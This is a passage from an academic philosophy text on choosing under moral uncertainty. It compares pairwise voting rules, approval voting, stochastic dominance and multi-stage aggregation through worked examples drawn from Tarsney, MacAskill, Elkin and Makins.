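If every theory supplies a ranking, the agent can compare options two at a time. One option beats another if the theories that rank it higher have more combined credence than those that rank it lower. In the case of the judge Julia, MFO selects conviction, which has the most credence in its favor (.35). But the retrial beats conviction by .65 to .35 and acquittal by .69 to .31, so a pairwise rule selects the retrial.

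Sometimes no option beats all the others, as with these three theories.

| Theory | Credence | Ranking |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .40 | A, B, C, D |
| 2 | .35 | B, C, D, A |
| 3 | .25 | C, D, A, B |

A beats B by .65 to .35, B beats C by .75 to .25, and C beats A by .6 to .4. For cycles like this, Tarsney proposed in 2019 that the agent may choose any option in the McKelvey uncovered set from voting theory. As Duggan defines it in *Uncovered Sets* (2011), X covers Y if X beats Y, every option that beats X also beats Y, and every option that beats or ties X also beats or ties Y. The uncovered set contains the options that no other option covers.

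D is not in the set, although it beats A by .6 to .4. All three theories rank C above D, and B, the only option that beats C, also beats D, so C covers D. Nothing covers the other three. For example, C beats A but doesn't cover it, because B beats C and doesn't beat A. The agent may therefore choose A, B or C.

This rule does not turn ranks into numbers, and it avoids the reversal in the earlier Borda example, where adding C made B overtake A. In that example, A beats both B and C, so it remains the only permissible choice. Adding an option can still change which choices are permissible. In the table above, the agent would have to choose A if only A and B were available, but adding C makes B permissible too.

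MacAskill's main objection to pairwise rules was that they violate Updating Consistency. Tarsney thinks this objection loses most of its force against the uncovered set, but violations remain possible. Suppose an agent has credence .24 in the ranking A, B, C; .35 in C, B, A; .25 in B, A, C; and .16 in A, C, B. B beats A, A beats C, and C narrowly beats B, so all three are permissible. If her credence in the ranking A, B, C rises to .30 and the others shrink in proportion, B beats both A and C. A is then no longer permissible, even though the theory that gained credence ranks A first.

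### Approval voting and incomparable options

Lee Elkin argued in 2024 that an extension of the Borda rule to incomplete rankings fails, and proposed approval voting instead. A simple extension, which ignores any options incomparable with the one being scored, illustrates the difficulty.

Suppose a theory with credence .7 ranks A above B and leaves C incomparable with both. It gives A a score of 1, C a score of 0 and B a score of –1, as if C lay midway between A and B. A second theory, with credence .3, ranks C first, A second and B third, and gives them scores of 2, 0 and –2.

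| Option | Average Borda score | Credence in theories that approve it |
|---|---|---|
| A | .7 | .7 |
| B | –1.3 | 0 |
| C | .6 | 1 |

The extended Borda rule selects A, although one theory ranks C above A and neither ranks A above C. Rescaling the theories to equal variance increases A's lead.

Under approval voting, each theory approves some options and not others, and the option whose approving theories have the most total credence wins. Suppose each theory approves every option that it doesn't rank below another. Then the first theory approves A and C, the second approves only C, and C wins. A theory on which all options are incomparable approves all of them, so it has no effect on the choice. A small credence in such a theory therefore can't make the options incomparable overall. Elkin also considers the simplicity of approval voting a practical advantage.

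If theories approve exactly the options they permit, approval voting is the same rule as MFO and gives the same verdict in the doctor's case. Theories could instead approve any option that is nearly the best, which would allow splitting the vial. But an ordinal theory doesn't specify which options are nearly the best.

### Alice's choice

Tarsney argues that depletion discards information that clearly matters. Alice is almost certain that some form of consequentialism is true but does not know whether beauty has value in addition to pleasure. As in the earlier example, her two consequentialist theories share a unit.

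| Theory | Credence | O1 | O2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | .49 | 0 | 1 |
| Pleasure and beauty | .49 | 100 | 0 |
| An ordinal theory | .02 | worse | better |

On the two consequentialist theories, O1 has a credence-weighted total of 49 and O2 has .49. Tarsney thinks Alice should obviously choose O1, but both binary and ordinal depletion select O2, because theories with a combined credence of .51 favor it.

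Alice could use whatever structure is common to the theories she has some credence in, rather than to all possible theories. She could then use MEC if she had no credence in the ordinal theory. But the slightest credence in it would make her discard every amount and switch from O1 to O2.

A defender of depletion could deny that the two consequentialist theories share a unit. If Alice then rescaled each theory separately to equal variance, the gaps of 1 and 100 would become equal, and O2 would win by .51 to .49 without any depletion. So the case is an objection only if some theories are comparable. But these two theories differ only over beauty, so anyone who thinks any theories are comparable will probably accept this comparison.

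### Three choices in a row

Tarsney's second case doesn't require any comparison between theories. An agent has equal credence in three cardinal theories and faces three choices.

| Choice | Option | Theory 1 | Theory 2 | Theory 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | O1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| | O2 | 0 | 0 | 10 |
| Second | O3 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| | O4 | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Third | O5 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| | O6 | 0 | 10 | 0 |

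Two of the three theories favor O1, O3 and O5, so depletion requires the agent to choose them. Together, these options are worth 2 on every theory, whereas O2, O4 and O6 together would have been worth 10.

Rescaling the theories does not help. If we multiply theory 3's values by 100, its totals become 200 and 1,000, and it still ranks the chosen sequence lower. MEC, by contrast, can never select O1, O3 and O5 as long as the scales stay fixed. If we multiply the three theories' values by positive numbers a, b and c, MEC can select all three options only if a + b is at least 10c, b + c is at least 10a, and a + c is at least 10b. Adding these inequalities gives 2(a + b + c) ≥ 10(a + b + c), which is impossible. But MEC does not always select the sequence worth 10 on every theory. If theory 3's values are multiplied by 100, MEC selects O2, O3 and O5, which is the best sequence on that theory.

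The scales must stay the same across all three choices. If the agent rescales the theories to equal variance separately for each choice, the gap between the two options becomes the same on every theory, and the agent again chooses O1, O3 and O5. The narrow version of variance normalization therefore leads to the same bad sequence when the theories are not otherwise comparable.

The result does assume that each theory values a sequence of choices by adding up the values of the individual choices. A theory could instead judge the sequence as a whole, and its value might then differ from the sum. But some theories do add values, as when a utilitarian whose three choices affect different people adds up the benefits.

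An agent who foresees all three choices could instead apply depletion to whole plans. Every theory ranks the plan worth 10 above the plan worth 2, so the better plan covers the worse one and removes it from the uncovered set. MFO also rejects the worse plan, but it selects a plan that is best on one theory and poor on the others, such as O1, O4 and O5, with totals of 12, 1 and 1 across the three theories. This reply requires the agent to set aside the rule's verdicts on the individual choices, and it does not help if she fails to foresee the later ones.

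Tarsney mentions that one might also avoid the problem by ranking all possible options once and applying that ranking in every choice. Nobody has developed this version, and it is hard to tell what it would recommend, because the ranking of O1 against O2 could then depend on every other possible option.

### Moral and factual uncertainty

Tarsney's third objection is that depletion treats moral uncertainty differently from uncertainty about ordinary facts. Someone who ignored amounts under both kinds of uncertainty would always choose the option most likely to be best, so she would drink a cup of coffee that has a .49 probability of containing deadly poison. Nobody defends this, so a supporter of depletion must take amounts into account under factual uncertainty but ignore them under moral uncertainty.

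Where the agent draws this line can change which option wins. Tarsney imagines someone with credence .6 in utilitarianism and .4 in Kantianism. Kantianism requires P and forbids O. O has higher expected utility, but there is a .3 probability that P would produce more utility. If the agent first applies each theory under factual uncertainty, O wins by .6 to .4. If the agent instead asks which option is more likely to be permissible given the actual facts, P wins with a probability of .4 + .6 × .3 = .58.

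A defender can reply that a theory's verdict already reflects the agent's beliefs about the facts, so moral uncertainty begins only where the theory's guidance ends. This explains where to separate factual from moral uncertainty, but not why amounts should stop mattering at that point. Alice's two consequentialist theories agree about how to handle risk and use the same unit, so she could keep using their amounts.

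Tarsney argues that even if theories are never comparable, an agent could still use the amounts within each theory, either by rescaling them or by treating the theories as parties to a negotiation. Externalists such as Weatherson treat moral and factual uncertainty differently, but most of their arguments support ignoring moral beliefs altogether rather than counting them but ignoring amounts. Tarsney calls treating the two kinds of uncertainty differently "prima facie inelegant and undermotivated", a milder complaint than those based on Alice's choice and the three-choice sequence.

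### Stochastic dominance

The stochastic dominance rule treats moral and factual uncertainty alike and uses only the order of levels of choiceworthiness, not the distances between them. One option stochastically dominates another if it is at least as likely to reach each level and more likely to reach some level. The rule forbids choosing a dominated option. Suppose one ticket pays $1 if a fair coin lands heads, and another pays $2 if it lands tails. Both have a .5 chance of paying at least $1, but only the second can pay $2, so the second dominates the first.

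Tarsney, in *Moral Uncertainty for Deontologists*, applies the rule to a lexical theory. Someone who has a ticket to a game told a friend, while he was on strong painkillers, that he would help paint her house. He is certain that keeping a binding promise takes priority over everything else, but not that this promise is binding. If it isn't, he has more reason to go to the game. Suppose the probability that it is binding is .5.

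| Level of choiceworthiness | Chance that painting reaches it | Chance that the game reaches it |
|---|---|---|
| Breaking a binding promise | 1 | 1 |
| Painting without a duty to | 1 | .5 |
| Going to the game without a duty to paint | .5 | .5 |
| Keeping a binding promise | .5 | 0 |

Painting dominates, so he must paint. If the probability were .4, the chances in the third row would be .4 and .6, neither option would dominate, and he could do either. Painting is therefore required only if the probability is at least .5. If he instead assigned infinite disvalue to breaking a promise and averaged, he would have to paint at any probability above zero.

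The levels are easy to order here because both possibilities belong to the same moral outlook. With two unrelated ordinal theories, the agent must decide how each rank on one compares with each rank on the other. Tarsney argues that matching ranks does not turn them into amounts. But the agent cannot derive the matching from the rankings alone, and can run pairwise contests without it.

For this reason, stochastic dominance does not fit neatly into Tarsney's three categories. It ignores the sizes of gaps, as depletion does, but requires information that sparse theories lack, as enrichment does. Suppose that Alice's consequentialist theories share a zero as well as a unit. O1 then dominates O2 if the ordinal theory's two ranks both fall between 1 and 100 on their shared scale. If either rank falls outside that range, neither option dominates.

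The rule often doesn't determine which option to choose. It forbids drinking the coffee only if poison is certain, because otherwise drinking has some chance of the best outcome. In the three-choice sequence, O1 is more likely to reach a value of 1 and O2 is more likely to reach 10, so the rule allows either, and the same is true of the other two choices. The agent may therefore end up with the sequence worth 2 on every theory, although nothing requires her to.

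The dominance rule ranks two options less often as the number of theories grows. Suppose an agent has equal credence in n theories, which together place two options at random on 2n different levels. The probability that either option dominates the other is 2/(n + 1), which is two-thirds for two theories, one-half for three and less than one-fifth for ten. Real theories agree more often than random ones, so the rule should rank options more often in practice.

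Tarsney (2019), in *Exceeding Expectations*, shows that the rule can require much more of an agent who is also unsure how much value the world contains apart from her choice. If this background uncertainty is great enough, an option with a higher average dominates one with a lower average. But the result depends on adding an option's value to the value of the rest of the world, so it does not apply to theories that supply only rankings.

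## Combining theories in stages

Multi-stage aggregation combines similar theories first, then combines the results. It uses amounts of value where theories supply them, without assigning numbers to theories that lack them. In 2010 MacAskill defended a version that averaged the cardinal theories that shared a scale, added any other cardinal theories using variance normalization, and finally added the ordinal theories using a voting rule. By 2014 he had abandoned it because of what he called a "fatal problem". Tarsney argues that rival approaches have the same problem, and tentatively defends a simpler version as the least bad solution.

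### Betty's choice

Tarsney explains the method with a case. A saboteur has disabled the brakes of Carl's truck, which is heading toward five innocent people trapped in an alley. Betty can save them only by destroying the truck with a bazooka. This would kill Carl, who is also innocent, and destroy his cargo of twelve irreplaceable artworks and the only copy of a lost Beethoven symphony.

Betty has credence in two consequentialist theories that share a unit. Each death means losing 20 units of pleasure, and losing the art removes another 10. The second theory also counts the loss of 200 units of beauty, each worth as much as a unit of pleasure. She also has credence in two deontological theories, which disagree about whether to kill an innocent person who threatens others. Tarsney treats both deontological theories as binary.

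| Theory | Credence | Killing Carl | Not killing Carl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pleasure only | .30 | –30 | –100 |
| Pleasure and beauty | .30 | –230 | –100 |
| First deontological theory | .25 | permissible | impermissible |
| Second deontological theory | .15 | impermissible | permissible |

In the first stage, Betty applies MEC to the consequentialist theories. Killing Carl gets .3 × (–30) + .3 × (–230) = –78, and not killing him gets .3 × (–100) + .3 × (–100) = –60. In the second stage, she treats the two theories as a single theory with credence .6 that permits only not killing. She then applies My Favorite Option (MFO), and not killing wins by .75 to .25. If she had applied MFO to the four theories separately, killing would have won by .55 to .45, because MFO doesn't account for the higher stakes under the second consequentialist theory. The method also gives the verdict that Tarsney wanted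 in Alice's choice, since her two consequentialist theories jointly favor O1 and have a combined credence of .98.

The margin in the first stage does not affect the second stage. If 139 units of beauty were at stake, killing would have the slightly higher sum (–59.7 to –60) and would win by .85 to .15, but with 141 units it would lose by .75 to .25.

The deontological theories also have no influence on Betty's choice. When a class of theories has more than half the credence and permits only one option, that option wins whatever the other theories permit. In such cases the method selects the same option as acting on the most probable class of comparable theories, a view that Tarsney considers ad hoc. The two approaches differ only when no class has a majority or when the largest class permits several options.

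### The two-stage view

Tarsney finds it more promising to begin with the theories that have the most structure than to begin with those that have the least and enrich the results. His two-stage view rests on the principle that a rational agent should respond to all the relevant information available to her and should not invent any. He thinks no single rule can do this, because averaging is the right response to comparable amounts but does not apply to bare rankings.

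The agent therefore pairs each theory with its optimal aggregation rule, the one that best uses the information the theory supplies. She uses each rule to combine the theories that share it. She then combines the results with any theories that have only the minimal structure common to all theories, using the rule suited to that structure. That rule is MFO if the minimal structure is binary, and might be a pairwise rule if it is ordinal.

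One objection is that the verdict depends on an arbitrary order of aggregation. Suppose Betty's credences were .225 in each consequentialist theory, .30 in the first deontological theory and .25 in the second. The two-stage view would still select not killing, by .70 to .30. But if she combined the two deontological theories first, they would favor killing with a joint credence of .55, and killing would win.

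Tarsney replies that the order in the two-stage view is principled, because the view groups theories by their optimal rule. On this view, Betty also has a reason not to group the binary theories first. She will apply MFO to them in the second stage anyway, and applying it earlier would only discard the credence of the losing theory.

Another objection is that the method is too complicated to be a basic requirement of rationality. Tarsney at first favored a version with an indefinite number of stages, but changed his mind when he saw how hard it would be to define the order. He argues that the two-stage view is only as complex as the variety of optimal rules requires. It may even be simpler than its rivals, most of which deal with factual uncertainty separately within each theory before combining theories. If the optimal rule for a class of theories is the one they already use for factual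 uncertainty, the first stage can deal with factual and moral uncertainty together for the whole class.

Tarsney leaves open whether the optimal rule for a theory depends only on the theory's structure or also on what the theory implies about risk. Two cardinal theories that differ only in what they imply about risk would belong to the same class in the first case and to different classes in the second. Some of the arbitrariness remains until someone settles this question.

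### MacAskill's objection

The "fatal problem" with combining theories in stages is that it violates Updating Consistency. Suppose a theory ranks the winning option best. If the agent becomes more confident in that theory, and her other credences shrink in proportion, that option should still win. MacAskill adapted the condition from voting theory, where adding a voter with the same preferences as an existing one should not make the outcome worse by those preferences. He thinks it would be perverse if evidence for a theory counted against the options it favors.

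In his counterexample, theory 1 is ordinal, while theories 2 and 3 are cardinal and share a scale.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4/7 | 4/9 | first | second | third |
| 2 | 0 | 2/9 | 20 | 10 | 0 |
| 3 | 3/7 | 3/9 | 0 | 10 | 20 |

Before the change, the agent has no credence in theory 2. Her credence is 4/7 in theory 1, which favors A, and 3/7 in theory 3, which favors C, so A wins. After the change, she combines theories 2 and 3 in the first stage. The sums are 2/9 × 20 = 40/9 for A, 2/9 × 10 + 3/9 × 10 = 50/9 for B, and 3/9 × 20 = 60/9 for C. The combined theories therefore rank C first, and her credence in them is 5/9, so C wins in the second stage. Gaining credence in theory 2 has changed the winner from A to C, even though theory 2 ranks A first and C last.

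This happens because credence in theory 2 counts toward a joint verdict that conflicts with theory 2, just as the pleasure-only theory's credence of .3 counts toward not killing Carl. As credence in theory 2 grows and credence in the other two theories shrinks proportionally, A wins until credence in theory 2 reaches one eighth, C wins between one eighth and three tenths, and A wins again above three tenths.

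The one-step procedure that MacAskill and colleagues prefer selects A both times. After rescaling, each theory's best option scores 1.22, its middle option 0 and its worst –1.22. A's average is 1.22 × (4/7 – 3/7) = .17 before the change and 1.22 × (4/9 + 2/9 – 3/9) = .41 after it, while B's stays at 0.

Averaging on fixed scales cannot violate the condition. If an option has the highest average and a theory also ranks it highest, giving that theory more weight cannot put another option ahead. Tarsney replies that the rivals of multi-stage aggregation do not average on fixed scales throughout.

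### When the facts are uncertain too

Tarsney's first example replaces theories 2 and 3 with a single cardinal theory, which assigns the options theory 2's values if some fact holds and theory 3's values otherwise. The agent has credence 4/9 that the ordinal theory is true, 2/9 that the cardinal theory is true and the fact holds, and 3/9 that the cardinal theory is true and the fact does not hold. Under most proposals, the agent first works out what each theory favors given her factual beliefs. The fact has a probability of 2/5 given the cardinal theory, so the options' expected values under that theory are 8 for A, 10 for B and 12 for C.

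The cardinal theory, in which the agent has a credence of 5/9, therefore favors C, and C wins under depletion. C also wins under variance normalization, because the gaps between 8, 10 and 12 are equal and rescaling makes them as large as the gaps between the ordinal theory's Borda scores. Suppose the agent now rules out the combination of the cardinal theory and the fact. Her credences become 4/7 in the ordinal theory and 3/7 in the cardinal theory without the fact. A now wins, even though it was the best option in the possibility she ruled out.

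It is not obvious that this violates a condition about moral theories. Credence in the cardinal theory as a whole falls from 5/9 to 3/7, and given the agent's factual beliefs, the theory ranks C first both before and after. If it counts as one theory, C loses when a theory that favors C loses credence, as one would expect. The example violates the condition only if the theory combined with the fact counts as a separate theory. MacAskill and colleagues, who learned of the example from Tarsney, nevertheless accept that it is a violation.

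They tentatively favor taking a single average over moral and factual possibilities together. This overrides the attitudes to risk that some theories include. Suppose a theory values a .5 chance of saving a hundred people no more than saving 25 for certain. A joint average would value that chance as much as saving 50 for certain. MacAskill and colleagues answer that rules for dealing with risk belong to rationality rather than morality, and that their account need not accommodate mistaken beliefs about rationality. Tarsney cites Dietrich and Jabarian's *Decision under normative uncertainty* for an attempt to reduce this problem.

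The example also requires moral and factual beliefs to depend on each other. After the change, the fact is impossible given the cardinal theory but may still be possible given the ordinal one. Tarsney considers this unusual but entirely possible.

Podgorski gives several examples of such dependence in *Normative Uncertainty and the Dependence Problem*. In one, someone believes that a perfectly good and all-knowing being designed the best possible world, but is unsure whether a variety of intelligent species makes a world better. If she became convinced that it does, she should become more confident that intelligent life exists elsewhere. In a more ordinary case, someone knows that her wise friend Ulrikke volunteers for the worthiest cause on Saturdays, so where she expects to find Ulrikke on a Saturday depends on which moral theory she thinks is true.

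The first of these cases can produce the change that Tarsney needs. Suppose the cardinal theory values a variety of intelligent species, and the fact is that humans are the only one. An agent who becomes certain that such a designer exists must rule out the combination of that theory and that fact. If this discovery is equally likely on all the other combinations, her credences in them keep their proportions. *Is Normative Uncertainty Irrelevant if Your Descriptive Uncertainty Depends on It?* (2021) disputes what follows from dependence and defends the view that only factual uncertainty matters to what we ought to do. Tarsney's example requires only that dependence can occur.

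### When only some theories are comparable

Tarsney's second example involves only moral uncertainty, so it avoids the doubt about what counts as a theory. All three theories are cardinal. Theories 4 and 5 share a scale, but theory 6 is not comparable with either.

| Theory | Credence before | Credence after | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0 | .3 | 1 | 0 | –1,000,000,000 |
| 5 | 4/7 | .4 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
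| 6 | 3/7 | .3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Before the change, theories 5 and 6 have the same variance, so the gap between A and B is the same size on both, and A wins because theory 5 is more probable. After the change, MacAskill and colleagues would rescale theories 4 and 5 as a group, by the variance of all their values on the common scale. If the values are weighted by credence, as Tarsney assumes, the group's standard deviation is about 350 million. Dividing by this shrinks the gap of 1 between A and B to almost nothing, so the ranking depends on theory 6, and B wins. Credence in theory 4 therefore makes A lose, even though theory 4 ranks A first.

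B wins even if the credence in theory 4 is one in a quintillion (10⁻¹⁸) instead of .3, because the variance depends on the square of the billion. Tarsney adds that rescaling by the range between the best and worst values instead of the variance would cause the same reversal.

A defender of enrichment can avoid this result by claiming that all theories are comparable. The agent could then average on fixed scales without ever rescaling by variance. Tarsney finds this claim "prima facie very implausible". Enrichment would also need a natural exchange rate between the Borda scores of ordinal theories and the values of cardinal ones, and it is hard to see what could supply one.

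Even cardinal theories can be difficult to compare, as average and total utilitarianism show. Brian Hedden, whose argument MacAskill and colleagues discuss, treats a unit of average wellbeing as equal to a unit of total wellbeing. He imagines a policy that would increase the population from 6 billion to 24 billion and halve average happiness. MEC then recommends the policy unless the agent is more than 99.99999999 percent confident in average utilitarianism. Other exchange rates only change how large the population increase must be before total utilitarianism dominates. Some philosophers accept this dominance, so the case does not prove that the theories are incomparable.

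MacAskill and colleagues point out that other theories do seem comparable, such as two versions of utilitarianism that differ only over whether animals count. Tarsney's example requires only that some theories be comparable and others not, regardless of how many there are of each.

### A single scale of desire

Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, proposes a rule that does not require comparing theories' own values. The agent asks how much she would desire each option if a given theory were true, then averages her answers, weighted by her credence in each theory. She can do this even for theories that assign no numbers to the options. For instance, she may be unsure whether to tell a friend the painful truth about his singing, because she has some credence in an absolute ban on lying. The ban assigns no values to her options, but she can still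 ask how much she would want to tell the truth if the ban were correct.

All the numbers now measure the strength of one person's desires, so they need no statistical rescaling. The rule satisfies Updating Consistency, for the same reason that averaging on fixed scales does, if those desires stay fixed as her credences change and if, supposing any given theory is true, she most desires the option it ranks best. But Makins does not require her desires to match a theory's ranking, because he allows her to weigh morality against her own interests. If she most desires an easier option even when she supposes that a demanding theory is true, evidence for that theory can make her choose the easier option over the one the theory ranks best.

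The decision theorist Richard Bradley doubts that one can compare desires formed under different suppositions. Makins answers that such comparisons are familiar, as when someone wants to go to the beach if it is sunny but not if it rains. A more serious difficulty here is that the agent must still supply amounts that an ordinal or binary theory lacks. These amounts do not misrepresent the theory, because they describe the agent. But two people with the same credences may rationally choose differently because one of them cares less about morality. The rule therefore does not settle how much weight a bare prohibition deserves, since it relies on how much weight the agent wants to give it.

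### Whether shared failure is an excuse

Tarsney concludes that violating Updating Consistency is probably "an endemic defect" of theories about moral uncertainty. If he is right, a violation is not by itself a reason to prefer enrichment or depletion to combining theories in stages. But this conclusion is only comparative. It assumes that the violations are about equally bad, and it does not show that they are harmless. If it is perverse for evidence in favor of a theory to make a method stop recommending the option that theory ranks highest, it is still perverse when several methods allow it. One might therefore conclude that none of these methods is correct.

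They occur in different cases. In MacAskill's example, the one-step procedure selects A both before and after the change. In the example with theories 4, 5 and 6, the two-stage view selects A both times if it keeps incomparable theories in separate classes, because A is the joint favorite of theories 4 and 5 throughout.

The amount of credence needed for a violation also differs. In MacAskill's example, the theory that gains credence has to give its class a majority, so the gain must be roughly as large as the margin it overturns. Under variance normalization, a theory with almost no credence can cause the reversal if it assigns one option a bad enough value. In these examples, at least, the defect is milder in the two-stage view.

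### Three classes and three choices

This advantage requires incomparable cardinal theories to stay in separate classes. Tarsney argues that an agent who combines theories in stages can avoid the earlier sequence of three choices worth 2 on every theory when another worth 10 is available. But his argument assumes that the agent averages the three cardinal theories on scales that stay the same from choice to choice. The following test, which is not Tarsney's, instead puts each theory in its own class.

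The theories might be in separate classes because they are not comparable, or because they treat risk differently, if attitudes to risk affect which rule is optimal. Theories that differ only about risk could still add up values across the three choices, which involve no risk. With only one theory in each class, the first stage changes nothing. In the second stage, two classes with a combined credence of two-thirds favor O1 over O2, and majorities of the same size favor O3 over O4 and O5 over O6. Both MFO and a pairwise rule therefore require the sequence worth 2 on every theory. Tarsney's objection that depletion is inefficient applies in full, because the second stage is itself a form of depletion.

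The result changes if theories 1 and 2 of that sequence share a class and a scale. Their class then has two-thirds of the credence, so its ranking determines every choice. The chosen options are O1, O4 and O6, which are together worth 11 on each of those two theories and 0 on theory 3. This is very bad on theory 3, but no other sequence is better on all three. More generally, as long as credences and scales stay fixed and values add across choices, following a class with more than half of the credence never leads to a series of choices that is worse on every theory than another available series.

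The problem can return even with two classes if the agent's credences change. In Gustafsson's example against My Favorite Theory, a new argument will soon favor one of two equally probable theories. If the theories are in separate classes, the second stage follows whichever theory gains credence. The agent therefore always takes the risky option, even though the safe option has the higher expected value on both theories.

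Tarsney could place all cardinal theories in one class and keep their scales constant by fixing them by the theories' variance across all possible options, or across all the options an agent will face in her lifetime. He mentions both methods. Averaging would then rule out the sequence worth 2, as long as credences do not change between the choices. But if only some of the theories are comparable, the variance of a comparable group changes with the agent's credences. A defender of the two-stage view therefore risks the reversal caused by theory 4 if she merges the classes, and the three-choice sequence if she keeps them separate.
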